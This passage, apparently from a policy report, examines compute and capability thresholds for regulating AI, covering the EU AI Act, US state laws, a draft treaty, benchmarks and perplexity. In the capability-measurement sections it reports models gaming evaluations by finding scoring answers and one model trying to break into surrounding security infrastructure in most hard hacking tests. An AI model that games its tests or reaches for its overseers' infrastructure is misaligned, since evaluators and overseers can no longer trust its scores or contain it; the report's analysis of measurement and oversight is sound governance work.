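4. The Commission accepts or rejects the argument and gives reasons. Before a rejection, the provider can see a draft and respond.
5. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model itself and may fine the provider.

A provider whose model the Commission has designated under Annex XIII can ask for a reassessment after six months, and every six months after that, if it has new reasons.

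### How hard the presumption is to overcome

To overcome the presumption, the provider must show that the model is not among the most advanced. If it notifies before training, as the Commission expects, it must rely partly on forecasts of the model's test scores. The main reason for using compute is that a model's abilities are hard to know in advance, and the provider faces the same difficulty in its defence.

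Under the guidelines, the Commission will ask whether a provider's arguments are "manifestly calling into question this presumption", and it will not exempt a model because of its safeguards. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests is still a model with systemic risk, though its safeguards count towards meeting the provider's duties.

The timing also favours the Commission. A provider's duties begin as soon as the model meets the condition, and submitting an argument does not suspend them. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end only when it notifies the provider. That could be reasonable, since a false positive mainly leads to some testing and paperwork, and the Commission can still correct the error. A small company might disagree if the decision took a year, and neither article sets a deadline.

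### Annex XIII and models below the line

Annex XIII works like an alternative-evidence clause. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces its seven criteria:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the data
- the compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time or energy
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or biological sequences
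- test results, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- reach in the EU market, which the Commission presumes to be high once a model has 10,000 registered business users there
- the number of registered end-users

This list gives its criteria no weights and does not say how many a model must meet, a weakness Diver would recognise. It also mixes two hazards, reach and capability, so a mediocre model could qualify because it has 50,000 business customers, and a highly capable model with no customers could qualify on its test results.

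A provider does not have to notify the Commission about a model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations. Officials must therefore find such a model themselves or hear about it from the scientific panel, whose independent experts can formally alert the Commission. Under the Stockholm Convention, by contrast, any government can nominate a chemical that does not meet the numerical cutoffs.

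Modified models raise a similar problem. When one company alters another's model, the Commission treats the modifying company as the provider of a new model if the changes are significant. Its indicator of significance is whether the modification used a third of the compute used on the original. For an original that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the modifier would have to use 10^25 FLOP. Someone who removed a model's safeguards with a thousandth of that would be far below the indicator, although the change could still count as significant.

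### Reasons to raise and lower the same number

The Act defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models, and the European Commission confirms that this is not a fixed level of ability. As the best models improve, a model has to be more capable to qualify, which suggests that the cutoff should rise.

A compute cutoff meant to catch a particular danger should instead fall over time. An ability that lets a model help someone make a weapon is just as dangerous after better models appear, and developers need less compute to produce it as they find more efficient training methods.

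Suppose that the developers of the largest models use four times as much compute each year, and that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years, a cutoff that started at 10^25 should rise to 1.6 × 10^26 if it is meant to mark the largest models, but fall to 1.1 × 10^24 if it is meant to mark the ability. These two values differ by a factor of 144.

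Under recital 111 of the Act's preamble, the cutoff should be adjusted for "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". Algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower the cutoff if it is meant to track a fixed level of ability. Hardware efficiency makes large training runs cheaper, which is a reason to raise the cutoff if it is meant to identify the leading models. Officials will have to decide which aim matters more before they can pick a new number.

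### The EU cutoff in late 2026

The Commission can change the cutoff through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. This is much easier than amending Annex D of the Stockholm Convention, where a single government can block a change. But the cutoff was still 10^25 in the Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

There had been pressure to change the cutoff for at least a year. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher cutoff to ease the burden on their companies. Some experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also supported a revision. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal Commission note that put a review of the cutoff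 among the year's priorities and gave lower priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk. Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 in the coming months and that the Commission had still not committed to an update.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, and its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions, so the office evidently has a working view of which models belong to that class. Article 52 requires the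 Commission to publish a list of these models, but its pages on the two articles link only to the guidelines and show no list, designation or successful rebuttal.

It is therefore too early to say how well the presumption works. A published decision accepting or rejecting a provider's argument would be a good early sign, because other companies could learn from it what evidence counts.

### Ten times higher in California and New York

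California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, uses a cutoff of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. The total includes later training as well as the original run. Most of the act's heavier duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

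New York's legislature chose the same 10^26 cutoff when it passed its RAISE Act in June 2025, and added a condition that the compute cost more than $100 million. The bill also covered smaller models trained on a frontier model's output, a method called distillation, if the smaller model's own compute had cost more than $5 million. This provision addresses the gap in the EU's method of counting, which leaves out the larger model's compute. The governor signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

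The EU's cutoff of 10^25 and California's of 10^26 differ partly because the laws have different purposes. California's law is mainly about catastrophes, meaning single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, while the EU's also covers effects on fundamental rights and the wider market. However, nobody has shown that catastrophic ability begins at 10^26. That cutoff had already appeared in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order also set a lower cutoff of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because a specialised model might be dangerous in biology long before it was a good general assistant.

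### A draft treaty with a ban at 10^24

MIRI's draft treaty has the lowest cutoffs of any text described here and the most severe consequence. Under *Article IV*, governments would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and runs above 10^23 FLOP that further train an existing model. They would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to an international agency before the runs start. The agency could inspect the code and data, monitor the run and pause it. A run could go ahead if the agency did not respond within 30 days, but the agency could extend that period. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no approval.

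| Compute of an invented model | EU | California | MIRI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^22 | Probably not general-purpose | Below the cutoff | Report and monitoring |
| 5 × 10^24 | Basic duties if general-purpose | Below the cutoff | Banned |
| 3 × 10^25 | Presumed systemic risk if general-purpose | Below the cutoff | Banned |
| 2 × 10^26 | Presumed systemic risk if general-purpose | Frontier model | Banned |

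MIRI admits that nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence, which the draft defines as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Researchers have found regular relationships, called scaling laws, between compute and how accurately a model predicts text. But these assume that algorithms and data stay the same, and nobody can convert this accuracy into a probability that the model is dangerous. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and says the right response is to brake hard.

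It therefore sets a cutoff below the training compute of models that people already use. It puts DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24, and says that even today's frontier models are not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. The ban would thus produce many false positives by design.

A cutoff of 10^24 FLOP leaves a smaller safety margin than it appears to. MIRI expects a treaty to take one or two years to come into effect. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, training a model as capable as gpt-oss-120B would take less than 10^24 FLOP after about 18 months. Someone who accepts the need for a ban could therefore reasonably think the cutoff is too high, while someone who doubts the danger will see it as a ban on repeating what companies have already done safely.

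To deal with this drift, the draft would let a technical body under the treaty change the cutoffs and would have governments restrict research into better training methods. The restriction would keep the relation between compute and ability roughly stable if it worked, but research is harder to monitor than large data centers, and if the restriction failed, the cutoff would become an unreliable guide to ability much faster. The agency's executive council could also allow exceptions, by a two-thirds vote, for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars.

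Article II of the draft sensibly requires a developer to count the higher of its actual operations and the equivalent number at 16-bit precision, so it cannot lower the total by reporting its work in a different number format.

The draft also counts any linked group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s as a covered cluster. At full speed, 16 H100s would take 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, so MIRI thinks a small group might be caught before it finished. But they would reach 10^22 FLOP in just over seven days. An operator with 15 H100s could therefore complete a reportable run in about eight days without having a covered cluster. MIRI concedes that even clusters of 16 probably cannot be monitored reliably.

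### A conditional treaty

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposed a treaty with a milder consequence for exceeding a compute cutoff. Developers above the cutoff would have to undergo audits of their models, information security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable.

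In this design, a false positive leads to an audit, whereas under MIRI's draft it means losing the model. However, the conditional treaty depends much more on the auditors being right and having time to act before training produces something dangerous. MIRI would probably object that an audit of a finished model comes too late.

### How fast a fixed number goes out of date

Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of ability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. If it improves by a factor of g each year, the compute needed for a fixed ability after t years is:

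Compute needed = original compute ÷ g^t

For an ability that originally required 10^25 FLOP, this gives:

| Years | Threefold gain each year | Sixfold gain each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^21 |

The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024), which MIRI cites. The paper estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months, or annual gains between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold. After two years, an ability that once took 10^25 FLOP could need anywhere from 3.6 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^24 FLOP. MIRI thinks more recent gains have been much faster than threefold a year, which would make the sixfold column more accurate.

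These gains may not apply to all developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) attributes most of the improvement since 2012 to changes whose benefits grow with scale, so small models gained far less. The most important of these changes was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If this is right, a small group would need more compute to catch up with an old frontier model than the table suggests. All of these estimates also concern how well models predict text, and the compute needed for a dangerous skill might fall at a different rate.

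To keep the cutoff within a factor of two of the compute needed for a fixed ability, officials would have to lower it about every eight months even at the slower, threefold yearly rate, and every four to five months at the sixfold rate. The computer export limits of the 1990s also needed frequent revision, but they were always raised, which pleased exporters. Lowering an AI cutoff imposes duties on more companies, and those companies are likely to object.

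### GPT-5 and compute after training

Ranking models by training compute can also put a less capable model above a more capable one. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, concluded in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 came out later and was generally more capable. OpenAI seems to have started from a smaller model and put more effort into post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to reason, follow instructions and use tools.

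A cutoff placed between the two totals would have covered the weaker model but not the stronger one. This matters little for a cutoff far below both totals, but more for one close to the training compute of the leading models, as 10^26 was at the time. OpenAI has not published either total, so Epoch's conclusion is an inference.

The EU and California include post-training compute in their totals, but a small amount of it can greatly improve a model. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) surveyed techniques such as teaching a model to use tools. Many improved performance on some task as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, typically for less than 1% of the original training cost. Suppose a developer trained a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and used another 1% of that compute on such an improvement. On that task,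 the model could perform like one trained with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, but its official total would be only 5.05 × 10^24 FLOP.

No cutoff described here counts the compute used to run a finished model. A user may get a much better answer by letting the model work on a problem for longer, or by running it many times and picking the best result. A model needs about two operations per parameter for each token it writes, so the invented 100-billion-parameter model would use 2 × 10^19 FLOP to write 100,000 tokens in each of 1,000 attempts at a problem. It would take 500,000 such problems to use as much compute as the EU cutoff. Adding this compute to the training total would do little to close this gap, because much depends on how the user applies it to a single task.

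### Compute as a first filter

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Sara Hooker (2024) argues that current compute cutoffs are shortsighted and likely to fail to reduce risk, because the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Defenders usually reply that a cutoff should only identify which models need a closer look. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend compute as an initial filter but say that it should not by itself determine which precautions a developer must take. Direct tests of what a model can do would determine those precautions.

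This answers most complaints about false positives. A developer that has spent $10 million on training can usually afford an evaluation, and a harmless model can pass it. The conditional treaty uses compute in this way. The EU comes fairly close, because many of its duties above 10^25 consist of evaluating the model, but the provider must also meet duties on security and incident reporting. Under MIRI's ban at 10^24, no test result would let an ordinary developer continue, so the cutoff does not act as a filter.

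The reply works less well for false negatives. A filter protects people only if it passes dangerous models on to the second stage, and efficiency gains move more of them below the cutoff each year. Lawmakers could require notice at a much lower cutoff than the one that triggers the main duties, as MIRI does with its reporting line at 10^22 FLOP. The EU already has a lower cutoff of 10^23, but a provider whose model falls between that and 10^25 does not have to notify the Commission. At threefold yearly gains, an ability that needed 10^25 FLOP in late 2023 would need about 3.7 × 10^23 by late 2026, which is within that range.

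## Capability thresholds and the measurement of what AI systems can do

People who defend training compute as a first filter expect direct tests of a model to determine what happens next. OpenAI and Anthropic already use such tests this way, under frameworks they wrote for themselves. These frameworks set capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The frameworks are also starting to matter legally. In May 2026, OpenAI published a version of its approach to show how it meets California's frontier AI law and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act (OpenAI, 2026).

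### What the thresholds require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas and sets two capability levels in each. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help to create known threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat without human intervention |
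| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Develops working exploits for unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or devises and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

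Only the last cell contains a measurable number, and OpenAI calls it a lagging indicator. OpenAI's example of a fast generation is four weeks, which implies that a generation took about 20 weeks in 2024. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would finish about three generations at the faster speed before it could confirm that a model had crossed the threshold. The superhuman research scientist test is meant to give earlier warning but has no numerical cutoff.

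Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a sustained doubling of the rate of progress. Anthropic clarified the definition in April 2026 after readers pointed out that the wording was unclear. A company whose research had sped up threefold would be above Anthropic's threshold but below OpenAI's. Applying either threshold requires a measure of capability, because nobody can tell how much research has sped up without first measuring how far it moves in a year.

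Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* includes its capability thresholds in a set of recommendations for the whole industry. The two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are qualitative. The lower one concerns systems that can significantly help people with a basic technical background make known kinds of weapons. The higher one concerns systems that can help expert teams make new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes.

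Diver would probably say that these thresholds fit their purpose well but lack transparency, since readers can disagree about what "meaningful" and "significant" mean. OpenAI's biology threshold is better drafted than it looks, because it compares a model with the tools of 2021 and so doesn't rise as ordinary tools improve. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities does rise as the most advanced models improve.

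*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, praises the framework's structure but raises moderate concerns about its thresholds, especially for cyber. It also argues that the framework isn't much of a commitment, because the sections on safeguards don't specify a level of assurance. This omission is serious because the same safeguards could pass or fail depending on the level required, just as Chemical Q could pass at 50% confidence and fail at 95%.

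### From "cannot rule out" to Critical in 25 days

In a capture-the-flag exercise, the player breaks into a practice system to find hidden text. GPT-5 scored 27% on one in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI began planning as though each new model could reach the High threshold, and in February 2026 it released the first model that it treated as High.

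On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI based this judgment on a few days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. "Cannot rule out" is a low standard of proof, which EU officials also applied to D4. It let OpenAI act before it had a firm answer, by pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

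The firm answer came on 1 September in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). It cites this evidence:

- Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, meaning that the model may have met the answers in training.
- OpenAI therefore built a new set from 20 serious flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, all of them disclosed more recently. Astra managed to run its own code far more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Along the way it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.
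- Experts led tests against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Astra built an attack that took effect when the browser opened a single HTML file, escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control.

The threshold requires exploits "of all severity levels" in "many" hardened critical systems. OpenAI describes one browser and one operating system in detail, and its framework does not define "many" or set a pass mark for any benchmark. The company based its conclusion on the weight of evidence, and its judgment was probably sound. A working attack on software that professionals have hardened is direct evidence of the hazard, much as residues in polar bears were for PFOS. A pass mark of, say, 90% on ExploitBench would have led to the same conclusion, but with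 weaker evidence.

The procedure is less reassuring, because the company judges its own product. Under the framework, a group of OpenAI leaders makes a recommendation, senior management accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says only that the advisory group "may" review a determination. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development at Critical until it had specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI held back parts of Astra's training, but it restarted its large training run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical. It was already rewriting the framework by then, as Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, and it first had to apply the framework at this level that same month.

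Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 met its lower chemical and biological threshold but not its higher one. The second finding depends more on judgment. The steps for making known weapons are established, so experts can check how much further a novice gets with the model's help. There is no reference case for a weapon worse than any past catastrophe, and nobody can safely run the full test, so no routine measurement will reveal whether Anthropic has underestimated the model.

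### One model with three time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes what may be the best-known single measure of AI capability, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, with length measured by how long a skilled person takes. METR runs the model on tasks of many lengths, fits a curve to its success rate and finds where the curve crosses 50%. In June 2026, the time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model had cheated.

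A model cheats when it gets credit without doing the task, for example by finding the answers that the scoring program uses. An evaluator can count such a run as a failure, count it as a success, or leave it out. The table shows how each choice affects the results of a hypothetical model that makes ten attempts at each task length.

| Task length | Honest successes | Cheated runs | Success rate if cheating fails | If cheated runs are left out | If cheating passes |
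|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 | 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 4 hours | 7 | 1 | 70% | 78% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 4 | 3 | 40% | 57% | 70% |
| 64 hours | 1 | 6 | 10% | 25% | 70% |
| Time horizon | | | About 10 hours | About 22 hours | Beyond the longest task |

The model cheats mostly on long tasks, which determine where the success-rate curve crosses 50%. In the last column, the success rate never falls to 50%, so any horizon is extrapolated beyond the data.

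GPT-5.6 Sol also tried to cheat in OpenAI's own tests. When OpenAI gave it very hard hacking tasks in a simulation without production safeguards, it tried to get into the surrounding security infrastructure in 56% of tests, while Astra never did.

Counting cheating as failure is reasonable when the goal is to measure what work the model can do without cheating. It could be perverse in a law about dangerous capability, because a model that breaks into the scoring system would score zero despite having demonstrated a skill the law is meant to address.

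### The software around the model

A model needs a harness, the software that feeds it information, carries out its actions and controls how much of the past it can see. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that sets reasoning tests, ran GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with two different harnesses. The test puts a model in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so it has to work out the rules by trial and error. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context, the text it can take into account at one time.

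In a long game, a model can work out a rule early and need it a hundred moves later. If the harness has dropped the early moves by then, the model has to work out the rule again. Better context management can therefore raise the score without any change to the model. Astra, for example, would have fallen above or below an 80% cutoff depending on how the harness managed its context.

The standard harness gives the fairer comparison between companies. For a hazard test, the higher figure is more relevant because a hostile user would choose the harness that works best. Inherent capability was likewise the more relevant measure for China's M-11 missile. But while engineers can calculate how far a missile flies with a 500 kg payload, nobody can calculate how well a model would do with the best possible harness. Someone may write a better harness next month that raises a model from below the legal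 threshold to above it.

### Tests that mark correct answers wrong

OpenAI's audits in 2026 found many faulty tasks in two coding benchmarks. One was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems graded by running tests on the model's solution. Auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. A test can do this by requiring a detail missing from the task description, such as a particular function name.

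About 82 of the 500 problems are therefore faulty. A perfect programmer who had never seen the answers could fail all of them and score about 84%. The audit also found that some of the problems were in the training data of leading models, and a model that has memorized the original solution can pass even an unfair test. So near the top of the scale, where a legal cutoff of 85% would have fallen, a higher score might reflect more memorization rather than better programming.

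These faults were hard to see while models were weak, because when a model failed a faulty problem, the problem just seemed hard. Other benchmarks may have the same weakness. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models and ask whether each supported the claims people made from it. Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests to compare models. Many were meant to measure concepts like "reasoning" that had no settled definition, so two benchmarks with the same label could be measuring different things.

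Developers also revise tests after using them. On 22 September, 19 days after Astra's launch, OpenAI added a note to its safety documentation, saying it had updated some of its alignment evaluations and was including Astra's results on the new versions. Correcting a test is good practice, but a cutoff written for the old version may not be valid for the new one.

### A simulated company network

The strongest evidence that capability can be measured comes from tests with a concrete outcome. The UK government's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it. The test is scored on whether the model gains full control, with partial credit for the steps it completes.

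Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished the attack. Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 on average and took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10. These results are easy to interpret and closely related to the hazard, and they distinguish a model that never finished the attack from models that sometimes did.

Ten attempts per model are too few to show which of the two models that finished is the better attacker. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%, and with 2 successes it runs from about 3% to 56%. An evaluator could reduce this uncertainty by running more attempts. At a true success rate of 30%, 100 attempts would narrow the interval to roughly 21% to 40%.

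Running more attempts would not settle which conditions to test under. Models get further when the institute lets them write more text, so a result needs to be stated with its text budget, just as a missile's range is stated with its payload. The simulated network also had no defenders trying to stop the attack, so the test measures what a model can do to a poorly defended company, which is an easier target than what OpenAI means by a hardened one.

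### Novices in a biology laboratory

Biology is harder to simulate, so Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a physical trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience either to use AI models or to rely on the internet alone. Over the summer of 2025, the participants attempted tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

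Few participants in either group completed the core series of tasks, 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. Its largest lead was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have raised the chance of success considerably or lowered it.

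This trial is the closest anyone has come to measuring what OpenAI's High threshold for biology describes, though its control group had the internet of 2025 rather than the tools of 2021. It also took months to run and analyse, and companies had released stronger models by the time the results came out in February 2026. Developers can use a test this slow to check whether earlier judgments were right, but not to decide whether to release a model next month.

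### Random error and the choice of method

In the constructed half-life example, laboratory results scattered around the true value by a factor of two. To allow comparison, the table shows the AI results as ratios, with the top of each range divided by the bottom.

| Measurement | Top of range ÷ bottom | Main source of the spread |
|---|---|---|
| Half-life from one laboratory test, 95% range | 15 | Random error |
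| Effect of AI on novices, 95% interval | 3.5 | Number of participants |
| Mythos Preview's success rate on the network, 95% interval | About 10 | Ten attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon | At least 24 | How to score cheating |
| Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | 1.6 | Choice of harness |

The biology trial is more precise than the half-life test. Its interval corresponds to scatter by a factor of about 1.4, compared with a factor of two in the laboratory. The trial looks inconclusive because its result lies close to the values that matter. If the uncertainty follows a lognormal curve and a law set the cutoff at a doubling of success, there would be about a 13% chance that these models were over it and about a 15% chance that they gave no help at all. A regulator could work with such figures, particularly if it only had to decide whether to look further.

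Averaging four independent half-life tests halves the scatter, but running GPT-5.6 Sol four times as often would leave its three time-horizon figures about as far apart, because they come from different scoring rules. A law could choose one rule, as ECHA's committee chose 12 °C for persistence tests. That would make results repeatable, but it would not show that the chosen rule tracks danger, and a developer could train a model to do well or badly under it.

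(The ratio flatters ARC-AGI-3, whose scores cannot go above 100%. Measured by failures, Astra went from 37.3% to 0.1%.)

A law could reasonably require a review when a model completes a fixed attack, tested under stated conditions and with enough attempts. None of these measures is good enough to settle a model's legal status alone. The chip limits could settle a product's export status because anyone who knows its speed and die area gets the same answer.

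### Perplexity as a common scale

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a more general number. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and to set shared limits. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token of a text:

Log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next)

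The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's main test set, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. A lower loss is better. If these figures use natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 0.8 is equivalent to a choice among 2.2.

Perplexity has an advantage over training compute as the basis for a cutoff. A more efficient training method improves a model's perplexity without raising its compute, so a perplexity cutoff would not go out of date in the same way.

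Pachocki concedes that the measure misses gains from post-training, such as step-by-step reasoning. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar values although almost three years separate them. A cutoff that covered GPT-5.2 would therefore also have covered GPT-4, or come very close to covering it.

Companies also split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, with a total loss of 200. If one company splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their models have log-perplexities of 0.8 and 1.0. That gap is larger than the one between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead would remove it. Microsoft reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 model, which is comparable with OpenAI's figures only because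 Microsoft split text into tokens the same way and, with permission, used the same test data.

Better perplexity does not always mean more correct answers either, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically. Suppose two invented models answer ten yes-or-no questions. Model A gives the right answer a probability of 99% on nine of them and 0.1% on the tenth. Model B gives the right answer 55% on seven and 45% on three. A is right nine times and B seven, but B looks better because its log-perplexity is lower, at 0.66 against A's 0.70. A's one confident mistake adds more to its total log loss than all ten answers add to B's.

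The largest gap is that the number doesn't clearly show what the hazard will be. Pachocki reports that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and that nobody could clearly tell in advance which abilities would appear at which value. He expects more abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.7 but doesn't know which ones. Stockholm's drafters could at least check their numbers against 12 chemicals known to be harmful.

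OpenAI has not yet named a limit. Its *People must remain in control of the future* recommends using perplexity alongside other evaluations, and accepts that interpreting shared standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment". OpenAI wants the first limit to hold until developers can monitor their models well enough. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal does not define this milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

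The perplexity figures are also hard to verify because, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), they come from OpenAI's internal code, which outsiders cannot check. Publishing the test data would let outsiders repeat the measurement, but developers could also train on the data and lower their perplexity scores without improving their models.

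## Ways to write a listing test for AI capabilities

A test score alone cannot yet settle an AI model's legal status, so the wording around the score matters a lot. The table applies five forms of clause to one hazard, a model that can take over a computer network without human direction. The "reference network" test, which simulates a company network, and the 20% figure are both invented.

| Form | Model text | Existing example |
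|---|---|---|
| Fixed cutoff | The annex covers any model that takes over the reference network in at least 20% of attempts. | US chip limits |
| Rebuttable presumption | The committee shall presume that the annex covers any model that takes over the reference network in at least 20% of attempts, unless the developer shows that the model cannot attack real networks in this way. | EU AI Act |
| Cutoff or other sufficient evidence | The annex covers any model that takes over the reference network in at least 20% of attempts, or that can carry out such attacks according to other reliable evidence. | Stockholm, Annex D |
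| Numerical criteria within expert judgment | The committee shall compare all relevant evidence with a success rate of 20% on the reference network, and decide by expert judgment whether the annex covers the model. | REACH, Annex XIII |
| Purpose clause with no number | No party shall allow anyone to develop or release a model whose purpose is to attack networks without human direction. | Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons |

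If the test is written as a presumption, further evidence can only take a model off the list. An alternative-evidence clause allows further evidence only to add a model, and expert judgment allows it to do either.

### Fixed limits that a rival can check

The fullest case for fixed limits set before training is MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which is designed for governments that do not trust each other. Its first article forbids governments to develop superintelligence "by any means", and its definition of superintelligence contains no number. A third clause makes the ban enforceable through compute limits. A developer that breaks these limits without authorisation is presumed to have been trying to develop superintelligence.

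Inspectors would never have to prove intent, because a company that exceeded the limit to build a better translation program would be treated the same as one that wanted superintelligence. This is harsh, but it avoids the kind of argument governments have had about what missile buyers intend.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that conditions that are easy to verify usually track the real risk less accurately. He would put accuracy first if governments feared AI as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. But he is discussing when to relax an existing limit, where a slow, accurate measure only prolongs the restriction. A government that waits for an accurate measure before imposing any limit may act too late.

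A verifiable number can also be close to arbitrary. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals. Only four specify how much training compute they would ban, and their limits run from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold range.

### Compute first, then tests

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, favours compute as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler do, and adds that capability tests could be a separate route onto the list. It argues against relying on tests alone because small changes in prompting can change a score, different evaluators may reach different conclusions, and it is much harder to show that a model lacks an ability than that it has one.

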